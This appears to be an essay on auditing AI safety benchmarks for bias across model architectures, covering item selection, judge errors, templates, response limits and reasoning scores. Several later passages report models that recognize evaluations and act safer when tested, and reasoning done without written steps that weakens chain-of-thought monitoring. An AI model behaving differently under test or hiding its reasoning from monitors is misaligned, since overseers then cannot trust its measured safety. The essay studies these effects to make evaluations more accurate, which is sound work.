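Builders should first record every model that took part in selection, including its version and what it did. A model may have written prompts, voted on whether they were safe, supplied the failures used for filtering, or helped calibrate a short test. These roles can tilt the results in different directions, so a list of names isn't enough. Ideally, builders would also publish the rejected items, which the later checks need.

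The next step is to compare scores on items chosen with and without each architecture. Here is an invented result for two sets of prompts, each containing only prompts that the models used for filtering had failed:

| | Filtered with transformers | Filtered with diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Other transformers | 68% | 80% |
| Other diffusion models | 80% | 72% |
| Lead of diffusion models | +12 points | −8 points |

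If the two filters are equally strict, selection moves the gap by about 10 points in either direction, and the diffusion models' underlying lead is about 2 points. Models from a third group, such as state-space models, can help show whether one set is simply harder. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, uses a similar control. Three general-purpose models were not used to filter its items, and it compares them with 15 models from the five families that were used. It also checks whether a model that did the filtering scores differently from others in its family.

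Builders can then repeat the selection with one architecture left out, as *Jailbreak Distillation* did with model families. For OR-Bench-Hard, the family version of this check would remove Claude-3-opus from the panel, choose the prompts again, and test whether it still refuses more often than GPT-3.5-turbo-0301. The architecture version isn't possible with the current panel because every model in it is a transformer. Builders would first have to add models with other architectures, and enough of each to meet the selection threshold. If a prompt needs three refusals and the panel has only two diffusion models, a prompt that only diffusion models refuse can never be selected.

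Comparing a subset with random subsets of the same size shows whether chance could explain a change in ranking. Zheng and Yang used this check for capability tests. In a random draw of 1,000 prompts from the full OR-Bench set, Claude-3-opus would usually refuse between 7% and 11% and GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 between 32% and 38%, so the reversal on OR-Bench-Hard is not due to chance. The check can't detect whether the full set itself favors one architecture, which also depends on the model that wrote the prompts and the three models that voted on them.

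Finally, test builders should report the scores for every mix of items they could reasonably defend. Suppose any share of type A between 60% and 80% is reasonable. At 60%, System 2 leads by 78% to 74%, and at 80%, System 1 leads by 82% to 74%, so the test doesn't support a general claim that either is safer. If System 1 led over the whole range, the exact mix wouldn't matter for the ranking. Builders should set the range before they see any scores, because otherwise a developer could defend whichever mix puts its own model first.

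## Audits of scoring and test conditions

A score can be unfair even when the prompts are chosen fairly, because it also depends on how testers present each prompt and how a judge marks the response. Either can affect the results of two architectures differently, even when the request is the same.

### Judges that look for set phrases

The simplest judges search a response for phrases such as "I can't help with that", which works only if the system refuses in those words. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, tried two phrase-matching judges on Mamba-130M, a small state-space model, using the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. One judge looked for typical refusal phrases and the other for typical compliance phrases. Both had a detection rate of zero. Thapliyal calls this a protocol mismatch rather than a meaningful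 comparison, because the model had no safety training and doesn't write structured refusals.

A model that writes neither refusal phrases nor compliance phrases would get an unsafe rate of 100% on a benchmark that counts every response without a refusal phrase as unsafe, and 0% on one that counts only responses with a compliance phrase as unsafe. The state-space design is probably not the reason the refusal phrases are missing, since a transformer without safety training wouldn't write standard refusals either. Thapliyal writes that the evaluation used empty response strings. If the two judges were also given empty strings, they would have returned zero for any model.

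Keyword matching can also fail on models that do refuse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without an added statement about the situation. On the plain requests, keyword matching and a language-model judge found almost the same rate of compliance, 17.9% and 18.0%. With a statement that the situation was real, the rate fell to 12.2% according to the judge but only to 17.3% according to keyword matching, probably because many of the additional refusals used words that weren't on the keyword list. A comparison on plain requests alone would have made the two methods look interchangeable.

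A word list fitted to real responses from one kind of model can still work poorly on others. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) built word lists for spotting safety failures from one model family at a time. The list built from Gemma scored 0.97 out of 1 on Gemma, 0.82 on Llama and 0.54 on Qwen. All three families write from left to right, so a list might transfer even less well to a diffusion model.

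### Judges whose errors depend on the system

A system's style can cause a language-model judge to misclassify responses, even though the judge doesn't rely on set phrases. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio as input, compared a judge's verdicts on 500 responses with those of people who didn't know which model had written them. The judge marked 43 of 314 safe responses as unsafe (14%) and 3 of 186 unsafe responses as safe (2%). All 43 safe responses marked as unsafe began with a clear refusal and then added harmless related material, such as why the request was dangerous.

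Suppose two architectures both respond safely to 80% of prompts. The first refuses in one sentence, and the judge wrongly marks 2% of its safe responses as unsafe. The second refuses and then explains the danger, so the judge wrongly marks 14% of its safe responses as unsafe. The judge misses 2% of the unsafe responses from each.

| | Truly safe | Safe but marked unsafe | Unsafe but marked safe | Score |
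|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 80% | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | 78.8% |
| Refusals with explanations | 80% | 11.2 points | 0.4 points | 69.2% |

The judge's errors have created a gap of almost 10 points between two equally safe systems. A DIF test will detect this only if the errors are unevenly spread across prompts, for example if most are on medical prompts, where the second system explains more.

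*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) measured an error of about this size. It gave AI agents the same 855 prompts with and without a memory of earlier material, and a person checked the judge's verdicts. The judge's false alarms rose from 35 without memory to 112 with it, while the unsafe responses it missed fell from 4 to 2. The judge therefore overstated the unsafe rate by 3.6 percentage points without memory and 12.9 with it, which added about 9 points to the apparent harm from memory. The judge's input also included the memory, which may have caused some of the extra errors.

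*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many of the judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The subset has about 137 responses per combination of model and attack, so the 13-point difference is only slightly more than two standard errors.

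The title exaggerates how bad judges are in general, because people labeled only responses that another judge had already marked harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are the easiest to classify. But the results are a good reason not to trust a judge's published accuracy when testing a new kind of system, especially with adversarial prompts.

### Prompt templates for diffusion models

A prompt template is the fixed wording around a test question, such as an instruction about how to present the answer. In *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how much the template matters for LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5. Using six templates for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they compared seven decoding methods, which are procedures for deciding which tokens to fill in on each pass.

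The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the template. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two templates averaged 0.539 for LLaDA and 0.495 for LLaDA-1.5, so about one pair of methods in four changed order. The standard method, which fills in one token per pass, scored between 71.7% and 77.3% on LLaDA depending on the template.

Some of these reversals could be due to chance. Elastic-Cache beat the standard method by 6 problems out of 1,319 with one template and lost by 10 with another. A second experiment gives better evidence that wording matters. Across eight nearly identical templates, LLaDA's scores varied by 1.1 points when it filled in one token per pass and by 3.8 points when it filled in four. Filling in four tokens per pass was faster, but it also lowered average accuracy from 77.6% to 66.0%.

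Zhang and colleagues' results show that one template isn't enough to judge a diffusion model. The hardware and the number of worked examples in the prompt also affected how the decoding methods compared. The study tested no left-to-right models and no safety items, so it doesn't show that common templates favor transformers. But if a team writes a template while working with transformers and reuses it unchanged on a diffusion model, a poorly fitting template could look like a difference in safety.

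### Response limits

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their study of 192 models. Their paper lists several reasoning models, including o4-mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, but gives no rule for responses cut off before the answer. The researchers removed responses that a judge couldn't score, but judges can often score an unfinished response.

That score depends on the judge. If a model runs out of tokens while still reasoning, a judge that checks for refusal phrases may find none and mark the response unsafe, while one that checks for harmful content may find none and mark it safe. The same unfinished response could fail on AdvBench and pass on HarmBench. This might also help explain the "contextual harm" trait that AdvBench and Health-ORSC seemed to share.

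Take a reasoning model that responds safely 90% of the time when it finishes but is cut off on 20% of prompts:

| Treatment of unfinished responses | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as unsafe | 72% |
| Count them as safe | 92% |
| Leave them out | 90% |

Leaving out the cut-off responses gives the right answer only if the cutoffs are unrelated to safety. A model may reason longest about borderline requests, in which case the 90% would leave out many of its hardest items.

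An equal token limit doesn't give every system the same chance to finish its answer. A reasoning model uses some of its tokens before it starts to answer. LLaDA's response length has to be set before it starts generating, and Zhang and colleagues found that a longer length didn't reliably improve its accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

### Scores that require written reasoning

Some safety tests, such as Li and colleagues', score a model's written reasoning as well as its answer. A system that reasons without writing produces no text for the reasoning score. If the tester counts the missing reasoning as safe, the system benefits from writing nothing. If the tester counts it as unsafe, the system fails every item. If the tester scores only the answer, the system takes an easier test than models scored on both.

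One group of systems can't produce written reasoning at all, so invariance is undefined for items that require it. A differential item functioning (DIF) test can't fix this, because it needs responses from both groups.

Tests of written reasoning depend on models needing to write out their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why transformers often need to. A single pass through the network allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so a longer chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Transformers should therefore write out their reasoning on hard tasks, but may not on easy ones.

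Models can now do more reasoning before they need to write any of it out. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best.

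OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without written steps. Two models could therefore both write out their reasoning and get a score for it, even though one does much more of its reasoning without writing it down.

When a model reasons in internal states instead of text, testers can still inspect its reasoning by training a classifier on those states or translating them into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that such models aren't necessarily harder to monitor, though the result depends on the task and the monitor. But a score from a classifier on internal states isn't automatically comparable with a score from reading text, so I would score only final responses and actions when comparing architectures, and report any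 results about reasoning separately.

### Models that recognize a test

Models also differ in how well they notice that they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Models with up to 2 billion parameters scored close to chance. Within a model family, instruction training raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, while turning on reasoning made no reliable difference.

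Part of this skill was recognizing the format of benchmark questions. When the format of the prompts no longer revealed their purpose, one Gemma model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508. These models are fairly small, but recognition is now common in some of the strongest ones. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技.

Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance with harmful requests by an average of 4.8 percentage points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. The models complied most often with the plain benchmark prompts, so these averages don't support Nayan and colleagues' conclusion that benchmarks make models look safer than they are in use. The differences between models matter more for comparisons. One of these statements lowered one model's compliance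 by 44.3 points, and describing the situation as hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's by 30.1.

Differences like these undermine the matching step of a DIF test. Suppose a diffusion model and a transformer are equally cautious in ordinary use, with θ = 0, but the diffusion model recognizes most test items as tests and responds to them as if its θ were 1. In a benchmark of 100 items, 80 look like tests and 20 look like ordinary requests. All 100 items have a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.

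If the analyst uses the 80 test-like items as anchors, they will match the diffusion model with transformers whose θ really is 1. Those transformers respond safely to 82% of the ordinary-looking items, compared with 50% for the diffusion model. The Mantel-Haenszel test would give Δ = −3.5 for these items, which is very large DIF. Purification would keep the anchors and flag the 20 items that show how the diffusion model normally behaves. If the model recognized all 100 items, the test would find no DIF and the model would look safer than it is.

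### Controls

Li and colleagues marked each response several times, which removes random variation in a judge's verdicts. Repeated marking does not correct the errors of a judge that consistently misreads a style.

Using several different judges helps, but a majority vote can't correct mistakes that most of them share. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that errors overlapped more between a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge (0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap) than between two Qwen judges of different sizes (0.52). *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

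Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark about human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, and another did the opposite. One judge's safety filter often stopped it from scoring responses that violated human rights. If testers drop unscored responses, the worst system may benefit most. Testers should therefore report, for each judge, the gap between architectures and the number of unscored responses.

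A sample of human labels from each architecture can correct a judge's errors. Let p be the share of responses the judge marks safe, f the share of safe responses it marks unsafe, and m the share of unsafe responses it marks safe. Then

true safe rate = (p − m) / (1 − f − m)

For the system that explains its refusals, this gives (0.692 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.14 − 0.02), or 80%. Using the other system's error rates would leave most of the false gap in place, so each architecture needs its own sample. Uncertainty about f alone would make the corrected rate uncertain by about 4.6 points either way with 200 safe responses in the sample, and by about 2 points with 1,000. The sample should include both responses that the judge marked safe and responses it marked unsafe, because m cannot be estimated otherwise.

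*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do the labeling. Two of the researchers each labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each response or seeing the judge's verdict or the other researcher's label. They settled disagreements before comparing their labels with the judge's.

One study's main result is further evidence that a comparison needs several models per architecture. The study trained 150 small transformers and measured which adversarial prompts each one failed to refuse. The weak spots of two models with the same initial training run had a correlation of 0.984. When the initial training used the same data but a different random seed, the correlation fell to 0.811. Some prompts therefore work differently even on two models with the same architecture, data and safety training.

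To control for templates, testers should run every template on every architecture and report the score gap for each template, because an average would hide differences between them. For example, diffusion models might score 8 points below transformers with a template developed on transformers, but 1 point above them with an equally reasonable template. Testers should choose the templates before seeing any scores, and include some developed on diffusion models.

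Testers can raise the limit on response length until almost every system finishes almost every response, then report how many responses were still cut off for each architecture. A model like LLaDA needs tests at several response lengths, because a longer setting may not help it. If the product will impose a strict limit, testers should also run the benchmark with that limit and score unfinished responses by what a user would see.
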